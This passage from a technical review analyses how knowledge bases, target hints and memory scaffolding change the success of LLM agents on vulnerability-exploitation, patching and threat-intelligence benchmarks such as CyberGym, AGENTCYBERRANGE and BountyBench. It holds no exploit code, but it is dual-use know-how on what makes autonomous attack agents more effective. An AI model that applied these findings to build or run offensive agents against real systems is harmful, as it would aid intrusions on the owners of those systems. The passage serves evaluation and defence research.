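Only system F's results changed much. The other five systems each gained or lost at most two successful runs out of 44, and together they succeeded 137 times with their knowledge bases and 137 times without. Some of these differences look larger in the scores because a hard challenge is worth five points. System B's rise from 83 to 90, which Peng and colleagues count among the significant improvements, came from one more success on an easy challenge and one more on a hard one. System E's extra point came from one more success on a medium challenge and one fewer on an easy one.

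The experiment shows that knowledge bases gave these six systems no large benefit, but with two runs per challenge it can't show that knowledge bases hurt in general. All six systems ran on DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2, and a model with different search habits might get a different result.

In the logs, agents seldom searched the knowledge base, which helps explain why the benefit was missing and also limits any harm the knowledge base could do. In system B, only 22 of 44 logs contained a completed search, and searches made up at most 1.8% of the tool calls in any log. In system F, nine logs contained a completed search.

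When agents did search, the passages often did not fit the target. On one challenge, two systems retrieved material about a flaw in how websites handle login tokens, which was unrelated to the actual weakness. Both eventually dropped the idea, one only after spending a long time on it. On another challenge, the agent retrieved passages about the right kind of flaw but not the unusual variant it faced. After the suggestions failed, the agent wrongly concluded that the weakness was of another kind.

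System F had the clearest case of interference. Its knowledge base included examples of common passwords, and the agent kept to those patterns and never got past the login page. Without the examples, it tried other combinations and got in. Peng and colleagues use this to explain the 15-point rise, but it may not explain all of it. If the knowledge base reached the model only through completed searches, misleading passages would have to have caused failure in almost all of the nine runs with a search to account for seven lost successes, so chance probably contributed.

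System A's knowledge base did help on one challenge, which used a publicly known vulnerability in a particular version of a web server. The knowledge base contained a tested entry for exactly that vulnerability, and the scaffolding applied such entries to every page it found, so the model did not have to decide to search. System A solved the challenge in both runs with the knowledge base and in neither run without it, which accounts for its entire four-point difference.

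That entry supplied exploitation details that agents often could not work out on their own. Across the 13 systems and the two plain coding agents, 25 of 30 runs identified the right CVE record, but only 8 recovered the flag. In the other 17, the agent had identified the flaw but could not work out how to exploit it fully. More capable models worked this out more reliably, but no model can have learned about a vulnerability disclosed after its training. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend up-to-date collections of entries for known vulnerabilities, even though they found little benefit from general collections.

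### What has to go right

Peng and colleagues argue that a knowledge base helps only if the agent searches at the right moment, recognises whether the result matches its situation, and uses the result in its later decisions. An agent that fails to recognise a mismatch can do worse than if it had never searched.

A simple expression puts the conditions together. Let $s$ be the share of tasks on which the agent searches and $m$ the chance that the passage it gets fits the case. When the passage fits, the agent acts on it with probability $u$, which raises its chance of success by $g$. When the passage does not fit, the agent follows it anyway with probability $w$, which lowers its chance of success by $l$. The overall change in the success rate is then

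$$\Delta = s\,\bigl[\,m\,u\,g-(1-m)\,w\,l\,\bigr]$$

Suppose an agent searches past incident reports to help it sort security alerts. It searches on half of the alerts ($s=0.5$), the report fits in 60% of searches ($m=0.6$), and $u$, $g$, $w$ and $l$ are all 0.5. The bracket is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, so the success rate rises by 2.5 percentage points. In a test with 44 runs, that is about one extra success, too small a change to notice. If the reports fit in only 40% of searches, the success rate falls by 2.5 points instead. Searching on every alert would double the gain in the first case and the loss in the second.

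Real systems are more complicated, and nobody has measured these quantities for an offensive or defensive agent. But the expression does explain why adding documents can lower a score, since a less relevant collection reduces $m$. The final score is also a poor way to diagnose a knowledge base, because it can stay the same either because the agent never searches or because its helpful and misleading searches cancel out.

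The "recognise a match" step has the most direct evidence. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) set out to separate what a model knows from what it can apply. They used GPT-4 to extract technical facts from 1,084 write-ups, had a different model discard facts that did not agree with the source, and turned the rest into CTFKnow, a set of 3,992 questions. Half are multiple-choice, and the other half ask the same things without the options, so the model has to work out which technique suits the situation.

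GPT-4o answered 87.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and 50.7% of the open ones. The other four models scored 34 to 50 percentage points lower on the open questions. Guessing explains only about 4 of GPT-4o's 37 lost points, because with four options, a model that guesses whenever it doesn't know must know about 84% of the answers to score 87.8%. Strict marking explains part of the gap, since the grader, another language model, accepted an open answer only if it would work without changes. Some questions probably also lost useful context when their options were removed. Five undergraduates who play in security competitions showed a similar drop, from 63% to 33%.

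Ji and colleagues conclude from this that models have learned most of the relevant facts but struggle to connect them with a particular case. If so, a knowledge base that repeats the facts adds little, but it could help a lot if it points to the right fact when the agent needs it. They built an agent, CTFAgent, on that idea. Its scaffolding runs searches without the agent having to decide to. When the agent reads code, the scaffolding looks for similar code in past write-ups and adds the lesson to the prompt. When the agent proposes a plan, the scaffolding searches again with the plan as the query.

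| Test set | Solved with retrieval | Solved without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (100 challenges) | 73 | 59 |
| NYU CTF Bench (200 challenges) | 18 | 13 |

The difference on the first set is large compared with any in the CRAKEN table, although Ji and colleagues ran each challenge only once. The agent at least identified the weakness in 82 challenges with retrieval and 76 without. The number of challenges it solved fell by more than that without retrieval, which suggests that the hints helped most with turning a correct diagnosis into a working solution. On the second set, the paper gives 7.5% beside the 13 solved challenges, but 7.5% would be 15 challenges.

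Two differences could explain why these results seem to contradict the April 2026 removal test. CTFAgent delivered its passages automatically, while four of the six systems in the removal test relied at least partly on the agent to call a search tool, and those four did no worse without their knowledge bases. CTFAgent also ran on GPT-4 Turbo, an older model with more to gain from a reminder. No experiment has varied only the delivery method on a current model, so this explanation is a guess.

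The timing of a search may matter too. When Shao and colleagues gave CRAKEN's hints to the planning model instead of the models that carried out the subtasks, the number solved fell from 42 to 34. They suggest that high-level planning relies on what the model already knows, while detailed work needs specific facts. The difference is again too small to be conclusive.

### Linked records in threat intelligence

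Defensive work offers the strongest recent evidence that the organisation of a knowledge base can matter as much as its contents. *CTIFoundry* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the same agent the same threat-intelligence material in two forms. The material was 321 summaries of security companies' reports, plus four public catalogues: CVE for individual vulnerabilities, CWE for types of weakness, CAPEC for patterns of attack, and ATT&CK for attackers' techniques. The catalogues refer to one another; a CVE record, for example, names the CWE entry for the type of mistake behind the flaw.

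In the plain version, the agent had a shell and a folder of files. In the CTIFoundry version, software had turned the catalogues' cross-references into links the agent could follow and grouped the different names for the same attacker. Seven search tools replaced the shell. The agent also had short written procedures, such as following an official link before trusting a similar-looking text. One search tool combined vector search with exact keyword matching and showed how many records matched, so that the agent could narrow or widen its search.

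The test used 691 questions from the CTIConnect benchmark, divided into nine tasks. Six tasks ask for catalogue entries and are scored by F1, which penalizes both wrong and missing entries. If a question has two correct entries and the agent gives both plus a wrong one, two thirds of its answers are right and it has missed nothing, so its F1 is 0.8. The other three tasks ask for written summaries, which a language model graded. The overall score is the average of the nine task scores.

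GPT-5.4 rose from 0.610 with plain files to 0.829 with linked records, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, rose from 0.470 to 0.745. Haiku with linked records therefore beat GPT-5.4 with plain files. Haiku also made fewer tool calls with linked records, 5.1 per question instead of 12.3. With plain files, its long searches mostly ended in wrong answers.

To find out which change was responsible, Cheng and colleagues tested the search tools and the written procedures separately with GPT-5.4.

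| | Without written procedures | With written procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Shell and plain files | 0.610 | 0.672 |
| Linked records and search tools | 0.746 | 0.829 |

The tools helped more than the procedures, and the two worked best together. In the office-work tests in the section on tools, by contrast, a plain shell beat special-purpose tools. The CTIFoundry tools probably did better because they gave the agent links that someone had already worked out, which a shell could not easily provide. The plain-file agent could read the records that every link came from, but Cheng and colleagues found that it sometimes retrieved the record that named the answer and then failed to follow the reference. This is a failure of the "use" step in Peng and colleagues' argument.

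The gains differed widely between tasks. On matching an attack pattern to its ATT&CK technique, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.317 to 1.000. That task takes its correct answers from the same official links that the tools follow, so a near-perfect score was to be expected. On the two tasks that match a passage in a report to catalogue entries, where no link contains the answer, GPT-5.4 gained 0.11 and 0.13, and the written procedures alone produced nearly all of the improvement. On tracing the history of a malware family across several reports, where the catalogues have nothing to link, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.804 and 0.802. Cheng led the teams behind both the benchmark and the system, so a test on someone else's questions would be stronger evidence.

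*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, argues that scores on structured knowledge tests give no reliable evidence about performance in real threat-intelligence work. It cites CyberThreat-Eval, a benchmark based on Microsoft's security operations, in which models had to sort 488 articles, follow up sources across 55 web pages and draft full reports. No model met the standard analysts would accept for telling similar groups of attackers apart. Resolving names in advance, as CTIFoundry does, might help, but only for groups whose aliases are already published. If analysts still disagree about whether two campaigns are the work of one group, the knowledge base has no correct link to follow.

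## Target information: how much success depends on what the agent is told

A fact about the target helps an agent more directly than a knowledge base does, because it narrows where the agent has to look. A knowledge base holds the same text for every system, so the agent must work out which passage applies before it can use it.

Suppose a security team asks an agent to find which of the company's 200 internal services still accepts an old administrator password. Each check takes five rounds and the agent has 100 rounds, so it can check 20 services and has a 10% chance of reaching the right one. A better manual that cuts each check to four rounds raises that chance to 12.5%. An inventory entry showing that only 16 services ever used that administrator account lets the agent check all 16 in 80 rounds.

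### Finding a flaw and using it

An agent that attacks or repairs a system has to find a flaw and then make use of it. For an attacker, using the flaw means exploiting it, and for a defender it means patching it. The chance of success is the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{find}) \times P(\text{use} \mid \text{find})$$

The bar means "given that", so the last term is the chance that the agent can use the flaw once it has found it. If an agent finds half of all flaws and can use 60% of those, it succeeds 30% of the time. Telling it where the flaw is raises the chance of finding it to 100%, and success rises to 60% if the chance of using the flaw stays the same.

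An agent's chance of exploiting a flaw often depends on whether it found the flaw itself or was told about it. Finding and exploiting a flaw share a limited number of rounds, so an agent that skips the search has more rounds left to exploit the flaw. A description of a flaw also usually contains details that help the agent exploit it. But the flaws an agent finds unaided are probably easier than average, which raises its success rate on them.

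### The 2024 experiment with public descriptions

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known measurement of this effect in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. They collected 15 publicly known flaws in open-source software, 14 from the CVE catalogue and one from an academic paper, and reproduced them in an isolated environment. Their agent consisted of GPT-4 and 91 lines of code, and it could use a web browser, a terminal, web search, file editing and a code interpreter. They counted a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts succeeded.

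GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when given their public descriptions, and one (7%) without them. Because the set is small, the uncertainty ranges are wide, roughly 62–96% and 1–30%, but they do not overlap.

The description counts as target information here because the researchers chose the one that matched the system. To explain the gap, Fang and colleagues counted how often GPT-4 identified the right flaw without the description. It did so in 5 of 15 cases (33.3%).

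| | With the description | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws the agent knew about or identified | 15 | 5 |
| Flaws it exploited | 13 | 1 |
| Share of known flaws that it exploited | 87% | 20% |

The description did more than name the flaw. Without it, the agent identified five flaws but exploited only one. At the 87% success rate it had with the description, it would have exploited about four of the five. Removing the description cut the number of flaws the agent knew about by a factor of 3, from 15 to 5, and the share of those it exploited by a factor of 4.3, from 87% to 20%. Together, these two reductions account for the whole drop from 13 exploited flaws to 1.

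The description therefore gave the agent more than the flaw's identity. It probably helped partly by supplying detail, such as the affected component and the kind of mistake. It also gave the agent an early start, though the experiment can't separate the two effects. With the description, the agent knew the flaw from the first round of all five attempts, and a single attempt succeeded 40% of the time. Without it, the agent may have identified a given flaw in only one of the five attempts. At a 40% success rate, one informed attempt at each of the five flaws would typically produce two successes, and would produce one or none about a third of the time. The agent also took about as many actions in both conditions, averaging 24.3 with the description and 21.3 without, so any rounds it spent searching left fewer for the exploit.

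Fang and colleagues write that 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, which the dates they list confirm, and that GPT-4 identified 55.6% of these. That percentage may have been calculated from the wrong total. No whole number out of 11 gives 55.6%, but 5 out of 9 does, and the agent exploited nine of the recent flaws when it had the description.

The description did not help the weaker models. GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none of the 15 flaws even with it, because an agent must both find a flaw and use it, and these models had almost no chance of using one they had found.

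### What models have done since 2024

Models have since become much better at both steps. *ExploitGym* tests only the use of a flaw, where the agent gets an input that already triggers a real vulnerability and must produce a working exploit. Of its 898 cases, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 (17%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%). Scores depend heavily on the set-up. The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* lists 25.95% for GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark and 39.5% for a specialised version. A newer OpenAI model had reached 48.5% by November 2026, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). The benchmark's developers estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws allow the kind of exploit it requires, so the practical maximum is below 100%.

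Models also find flaws that nobody has described to them. The same OpenAI model identified 81 severe flaws in the Firefox browser. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the high-severity and critical vulnerabilities published for 21 organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview. Some of that rise may come from spending, because the programme included up to $100 million in free model use. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used library whose maintainers had already scanned it with other AI tools.

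Epoch AI also explains how skill at exploiting flaws makes an agent better at finding them. Much of the work of finding vulnerabilities goes into checking suspected flaws that turn out not to be real. A model that can build a working exploit can test whether a suspected flaw is real, and companies that used Mythos Preview reported relatively few false alarms.

An agent with no inside information still does much worse. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) reports tests on 100 private web application exercises in which the agent gets no source code and no hints. In late November 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, completed 22. The ranking leaves out Anthropic's strongest models, so 22% understates what the best agents can do. It also understates how often they get partway, because an exercise counts only if the agent proves all four of its stages.

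### CyberGym's four levels of information

Comparing success with and without a description covers only two levels of information. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with four levels of information about the same flaws. It contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, all of them errors in how a program handles memory. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the patched version, which the agent cannot run.

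| Level | What the agent receives | The situation it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vulnerable source code | Searching for unknown flaws |
| 1 | The code and a short description of the flaw | A public report without a working demonstration |
| 2 | Also a crash trace, the list of functions that were running when the program failed | A full report that gives the exact location |
| 3 | Also the patch and the patched code | A supplier has published a patch that many users have not installed |

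The median project has 387,491 lines of code in 1,117 files. The median description has only 24 words, but it typically mentions roughly where the flaw is, what type it is and what causes it. The median patch changes seven lines of one file, so an agent at level 3, which sees the patch, knows almost exactly where to look.

With GPT-4.1, the agent reproduced 3.5% of the flaws from the code alone and 9.4%, or 141 of 1,507, with the description. Success was much higher again at the levels that included the crash trace or the patch. The 3.5% understates what an agent can discover, since only the intended flaw counts and large programs contain others. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the current versions of 431 projects, with only the code, the two models together found 25 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

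The description raised the success rate by a factor of about 2.7, compared with a factor of 13 in the 2024 experiment. One reason is that CyberGym's agents had the source code at every level, so they relied less on a description to find the flaw. The other is that GPT-4.1 could rarely build a working input even with the description. Of the 142 flaws made public after its training cutoff, it reproduced five without the description and eight with it.

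Scores at level 1 have since risen sharply, although the agent still receives the same information. The best model in the first round of tests, without extended reasoning, reached 17.9%. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, puts Mythos Preview at 83.1% in April 2026 and says that several companies now report more than 90%. The Decoder gives 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5. These scores show that current models can use a description very well, but it is unclear how much they need one, because almost everyone publishes only level 1 results.

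In one study of small models, a description of the flaw was almost always enough for the agent to find it, and the remaining difficulty was building an input that triggered it. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) ran twelve set-ups of models that fit on one graphics card on ten CyberGym tasks at level 1, three times each. Almost every run they examined, including failed runs, named the vulnerable function and stated the right hypothesis. On one task with an image-processing program, 13 of 36 runs failed because they never produced a file in a format the program recognised, so it rejected their files before reaching the flaw. Success also fell steeply as the size of the known triggering input grew, from 85.2% on the six easier tasks to 18.8% on the other four.

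### How reliable CyberGym's scores are

Information about a target helps an agent less when it is inaccurate. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) compared the description, patch and program versions of every CyberGym task with the crash report it came from. They labelled 338 of the 1,507 tasks (22.4%) as inconsistent. In 205 of these, the patched version still contains a flaw that fits the description, so an agent that triggers the flaw can crash both the unpatched and patched versions and get no credit. In 110 others, the description and the patch both concern a different flaw from the one in the crash report. The remaining 23 have a misleading description or an unrelated patch.

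Ding and Wu then checked which flaw each accepted input had triggered in one full run of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 at level 1. The model passed 1,286 tasks, a score of 85.3%. In 89 of them, the input triggered a different flaw that happened to disappear between the two versions, and in 10 the evidence was insufficient. Without those 99 passes, the score is 78.8%. Even on tasks with consistent materials, the input triggered a different flaw in 3.7% of passes.

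The 110 tasks with a wrong description are an accidental test of false target information. GLM-5.3 passed 63.6% of them by the usual rule, compared with 90.0% of the consistent tasks, and it crashed nothing in 16.4% of runs, compared with 4.5%. By the stricter rule the pass rates are 34.5% and 86.3%, but that comparison is unfair to the model, because an agent that triggers the flaw described has done what the task asked. The two groups may also differ in difficulty, which Ding and Wu did not control for.

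The critique also has weaknesses. A language model did most of the labelling, and no independent reviewers checked the verdicts on which flaw each input had triggered. Experts settled the 107 tasks on which two rounds of labelling disagreed, and a blind review of 90 of the other tasks changed two labels. The count of inconsistent tasks is therefore better supported than the figure of 78.8%. Either way, the gap between two models that score 84% and 86% is weak evidence of which is better, though both score far above GPT-4.1's 9.4%.

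### Hints in web applications and simulated networks

CyberGym gives the agent the source code, so the agent skips the search that an outsider has to do. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents from the outside, also at different levels of information. One set of tasks has 15 real web applications containing 110 vulnerabilities. The other has eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, most of them decoys, and the agent has to extend its access from one entry point to other machines.

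| Level | Web applications | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The application's address | The address of the entry point |
| 1 | Also which pages contain flaws | Also a map of the network |
| 2 | Also the type of flaw on each page | Also specific known vulnerabilities or other weaknesses, such as where someone left a password |
| GPT-5.5, level 0 | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.5, level 2 | 33.0% | 46.3% |

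GPT-5.5 had the highest scores of the six models at level 0. On the web tasks, the level 2 hints raised the number of flaws it exploited from about 18 of 110 (16.1%) to about 36 (33.0%). If the level 2 score measures how often the agent can exploit a flaw once it knows where the flaw is, then without hints it found about half of the flaws it could have exploited. This estimate is rough because each agent had 150 steps for a whole application, and hints also save steps.

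On the web tasks, the list of vulnerable pages brought most of the improvement, with gains of up to 21.8 percentage points. Naming the type of flaw brought smaller, inconsistent gains. The list helped because agents explored too little. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws two interactions from the starting page and 11% of those six away. On the networks, information about specific weaknesses helped more than the map, which gave several agents little help because they still had to work out which machine was worth attacking and how to reach it.

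Giving the agent extra attempts helped nearly as much as giving it hints. Liu and colleagues ran each agent three times, and the percentages above are averages over those runs. If a task counts as solved when any of the three runs solved it, GPT-5.5 reached 28.2% on the web tasks and 43.9% on the networks without hints. Different runs explored different parts of the system, so repetition partly made up for the missing information. Running the agent three times triples the cost, and it helps only if there is a way to confirm which attempt succeeded.

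At level 2, GPT-5.5 was told the page and type of each web flaw but still failed on two thirds of them. The agents also reported valid flaws that were not on the benchmark's list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program, but earned no points for them.

### What a ladder of hints can show

Giving an agent progressively more hints helps locate its weakness. If a fact raises the score a lot, the agent could use the fact but was not finding it. If a fact does not change the score, the agent either already had it or could not use it, and the score alone does not show which. In the web tasks, naming the pages raised the score a lot, which suggests weak exploration, and the logs confirm this.

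A ladder is less good at predicting performance in the field, because evaluators give the agent facts that are intended to be correct at the start of the task. A real agent has to use up rounds collecting those facts, and some of them will be wrong. In one of the simulated networks, the agents took over an internal wiki that contained the passwords for the next machine, but never searched it for them. A hint with the passwords' location would have let them skip the step where they failed.

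Suppose an agent repairs failed backups. It succeeds 30% of the time without help, 80% of the time when the evaluator names the cause, and 10% of the time when someone names the wrong cause, because it then spends its rounds on the wrong component. A ladder would report a gain of 50 points. Now let a monitoring tool supply the cause and be right with probability $r$. The success rate becomes

$$P = 0.8\,r + 0.1\,(1-r)$$

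If the tool is right 60% of the time, the success rate is 0.48 + 0.04 = 52%, a gain of 22 points instead of 50. If it is right less than about 29% of the time, the agent would do better without it. The ladder's figure is closer to an upper limit on what gathering information could achieve than to a forecast. It is also unclear how much of that gain should be credited to the model.

A hint also reveals that a flaw exists. Every task in these benchmarks contains at least one, but someone examining a real system does not know in advance whether it has any. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes FrontierCyber, a benchmark by the security company Irregular that gives models a goal on real phones, databases and online services, with no planted flaws and no hints. As a result, nobody knows beforehand how hard a task is or whether it has a solution.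 The amount of information can also change while the test stays the same. When someone publishes a previously secret flaw, a discovery task becomes a known-flaw exercise, so Irregular ties every score to fixed versions and a date.

### What the owner of a system knows

Defenders start with more information about a target than outsiders do. The owner of a system usually has its source code, configuration files and logs, and can give them directly to an agent. Outsiders must infer most of this from how the system responds. In the alert experiment in the section on tools, GPT-5-mini went from "uncertain" to a correct verdict because of log entries that only the owner could read.

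*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent's success at repairing software depends on what it is told about the flaw. The benchmark has 920 past vulnerabilities in 139 open-source projects. In one condition, the agent receives the crash log and the input that triggers the flaw, much as a developer does after a good bug report, and has to write a patch. In the other, the agent gets only the code and the means to build and run it, and has to find a flaw, trigger it and patch it without breaking the project's tests. Each run had a limit of $10 and 90 minutes.

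| Model | Given crash log and input: patched | Code only: triggered some flaw | Code only: patched it, tests still pass | Code only: that patch also fixes the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |

With the crash log, the three models performed almost equally well. Without it, they differed by up to 28 points, nearly all because some models were better at finding and triggering a flaw. GPT-5.4 patched 97% of the flaws it triggered (65.9 out of 67.9), compared with 87.1% of the flaws it was given, probably because the flaws it found unaided were easier. Removing the cost limit raised the share of tasks in which Claude Opus 4.6 triggered a flaw from 39.7% to 66.3%.

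The right-hand column is low because projects often contain several flaws, and the agent fixed one other than the intended flaw. Either repair is useful to the project's owner, but if attackers are already using the intended flaw, the owner needs that one fixed, and the crash log directs the agent to it. Shi and colleagues also found that a small share of the accepted patches only add a check where the crash occurs and leave the underlying mistake in place, so a person still has to review the patches.

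The same information about a flaw can help a defender more than an attacker. In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked agents to exploit or patch specific flaws from a set of 40 for which companies had paid rewards. OpenAI's Codex CLI patched 90% and exploited 32.5%, and Claude Code patched 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. Agents that the researchers built were more balanced, patching 45–60% and exploiting 40–67.5%. The defensive advantage therefore depended on the agent as well as the information. Current models perform well above these 2025 scores.

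Outsiders can sometimes get the same information as a system's owner. Anyone can read the code of open-source software, which most of these benchmarks use, and an intruder who has taken over a machine can read the configuration files on it. Owners' records may also be wrong, for example when an inventory omits a server that someone set up for a test and forgot.

Both attackers and defenders can learn from a published patch. Attackers have long compared a program before and after a patch to find the flaw it fixed, and CyberGym's level 3 tests whether an agent can do this. Defenders can use the same comparison to decide how urgently to update and to test whether their own systems are exposed. They can also check whether the patch works. Wang and colleagues found 18 past patches that had not fully removed the flaw, using inputs that agents generated during the CyberGym tests.

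Owners have to patch every affected machine, because an attacker needs only one that was missed. For many owners, this now takes longer than finding flaws. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's code-scanning tool has examined more than 30 million code changes, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both now see patching as the bottleneck. An agent with access to a company's inventory could read a new seven-line patch and list the services that contain the affected function, starting with those that accept connections from the internet. An outsider who read the same patch would still have to find out which of the company's services to try.

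## Putting results into the next request

Without fine-tuning, an agent can use an earlier result only if the scaffolding includes it in a later request, and the form in which it is included affects how much it helps. The simplest scaffolding appends every result in full. Other designs summarise old results, save facts in notes or a structured record, use a model to criticise the last attempt, or rewrite the opening instructions and start again.

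### One repair in three rounds

Suppose a small company's own program for printing shipping labels crashes on one customer's order. A developer builds the program with a memory checker, which stops a program when it reads or writes outside its own memory and reports where. The developer then asks an agent to fix the fault.

After each edit, the scaffolding rebuilds the program, runs it on the order that caused the crash and runs the team's existing tests. It returns any failure to the agent. The repair system in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) uses the same three checks and stops at the first patch that passes them all, or after 150 turns.

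In round 1, the request contains the instructions, the source file and the crash report. According to the report, the program wrote past the end of a 64-byte buffer (a fixed-size block of memory) while copying the customer's address. The agent changes the copying step to stop after 63 characters.

In round 2, the request also contains that edit and the output of the checks. The crash is gone, but a test with a long address fails because the label no longer has a postcode. Nothing in the crash report showed that long addresses were valid. The agent removes the limit and makes the program reserve as much memory as each address needs.

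In round 3, the new text is the second edit and a short result showing that the program built, the order printed without a memory error, and all 212 tests passed. The agent reports the repair to the developer.

| Round | New text in the request | New tokens (invented) | Length of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, source file, crash report | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 2 | First edit, full test output with one failure | 6,500 | 14,500 |
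| 3 | Second edit, clean result | 700 | 15,200 |

The model processes 37,700 tokens over the three rounds, because each request repeats the earlier ones. Most of the 6,000 tokens of test output in round 2 concern tests that passed. The scaffolding could carry that result forward in several other forms:

| Form | What the model receives afterwards |
|---|---|
| Full text | All 6,000 tokens of test output |
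| Placeholder | "Test output omitted", beside the agent's own reasoning and edits |
| Summary | "Limiting the address stopped the crash but cut off the postcode." |
| Structured record | Cause: address longer than buffer. Rejected: shortening the address. |
| Critique | "The first fix treated a valid address as an error. Find out which inputs are valid." |
| New opening instructions | The original request plus "do not shorten addresses", with the unedited source file and no other history |

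Repair systems often combine these forms. *ContraFix* (2026) carries a failed patch's changes, the error output and the earlier analysis into the next round. In *EviRepair* (2026), several agents each investigate one aspect of a flaw, and a review step checks their findings against one another. If a finding fails, only the agent responsible repeats its work, and the verified findings stay in the record.

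### Full history, placeholders and summaries

Keeping every tool result in the prompt uses many tokens. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found in *The Complexity Trap* that tool output made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of a coding agent. They tested two ways to shorten the prompt on 500 software repairs. One replaced every tool result older than the last ten turns with a placeholder but kept all of the agent's reasoning and actions. The other had a model summarize the oldest 21 turns once 31 had built up. Placeholders only slow the prompt's growth, while repeated summaries limit its length.

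| Model | Full history | Placeholders | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% solved, $1.29 per task | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

In four of the five set-ups tested, the three methods' success rates were within about three points of one another, inside the margin of error. The exception was Gemini with extended reasoning, whose success rate fell four points with placeholders and nine with summaries. Placeholders and summaries both cut the cost by roughly half in most set-ups, so the extra work of writing summaries brought little benefit over deleting old output.

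Deletion probably did so little harm because a coding agent can reopen a file whose contents are no longer in its prompt. An agent investigating an intrusion may not be able to read the same data again, because servers overwrite old logs and an intruder may delete files, so its scaffolding should save the full output before deleting it from the prompt.

A shorter prompt also limits context rot, the loss of accuracy as input grows. In a test by Deng and colleagues, accuracy was 94% when the prompt filled no more than 40% of the context window, 78% when it filled 60%, and 61% when it filled 80%. Deleting old text can therefore improve accuracy as well as save money.

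### What the agents forgot

A short memory is a bigger problem in penetration tests, because a detail from the first few minutes may matter only at the end. Peng and colleagues blame poor memory management for many failures of the 13 systems they tested. One system kept only its ten most recent messages and repeated attempts it had already made. Another summarised its history whenever it passed 6,400 tokens, which is less than the invented test output and edit from round 2, and its summaries dropped clues that the agent had not yet confirmed. These two systems scored 40 and 48 out of 130, well below both plain coding agents, whose built-in summaries started much later and left the latest rounds intact. The systems also differed in many other ways.

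Notes kept outside the prompt avoid this loss only if their contents are later put back into it. One system gave its agent tools for writing and reading notes. The agent wrote notes often, but Peng and colleagues found only two logs in which it read any. In one, it read them in the last round to summarize its work. In the other, a note led it back to a mistaken idea, and it used many tokens pursuing that idea. Another system's code contained a tool for saving findings, but the developers had not connected it to any agent.

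These failures resemble the knowledge-base results, where agents seldom searched unless the scaffolding did it for them. One of the more successful systems avoided the problem by inserting its saved findings into every request. Another kept one graph of tasks and a second of findings and how they supported each other, and had the model consult both when planning the next step.

One challenge required an agent to find two vulnerabilities and combine them, and only 5 of 30 runs did so. The two systems that kept returning their findings to the model succeeded in two of their four runs, while the other systems succeeded in three of 26. If the five successes were spread randomly across the 30 runs, those two systems would do at least this well about 12% of the time. The logs provide some further evidence that returning findings helped, because both systems' failed runs had also recorded that the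 two flaws belonged together.

One of those failures shows the risk of a lasting record. The agent misidentified the application's programming language early on, and the mistake ruined the rest of the attempt. A record should therefore include the evidence for each entry, so that the agent can check the entry again. *EviRepair* does something similar by re-running the test that reproduces the flaw before accepting a finding.

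Deng and colleagues provide a more controlled comparison. Their system's memory is a database of machines, services, passwords, open sessions and vulnerabilities, and the scaffolding selects the entries relevant to the current step. Using GPT-5.2 as the model, they added this memory last, after better tools and a better planner.

| Test | Without the database | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 104 web challenges | 77% | 85% |
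| 13 practice machines | 11 | 12 |
| 5 machines on a simulated company network | 3 | 4 |

The gain on the web challenges is larger than the usual variation of two or three points between runs. A gain of one machine on each of the other tests is weak evidence, although it fits the logs of the 200 failed attempts reviewed, where forgetting earlier findings accounted for 18% of failures.

Better models need some of this help less. Deng and colleagues argue that summaries mainly made up for small context windows. They expect summaries to become less valuable, but expect a record outside the prompt to stay useful on long tasks. In Peng and colleagues' tests, three systems without such a record combined the two vulnerabilities reliably once they ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The tests used a single web challenge, so the result may not hold for work that lasts for days.

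### Trying again without learning

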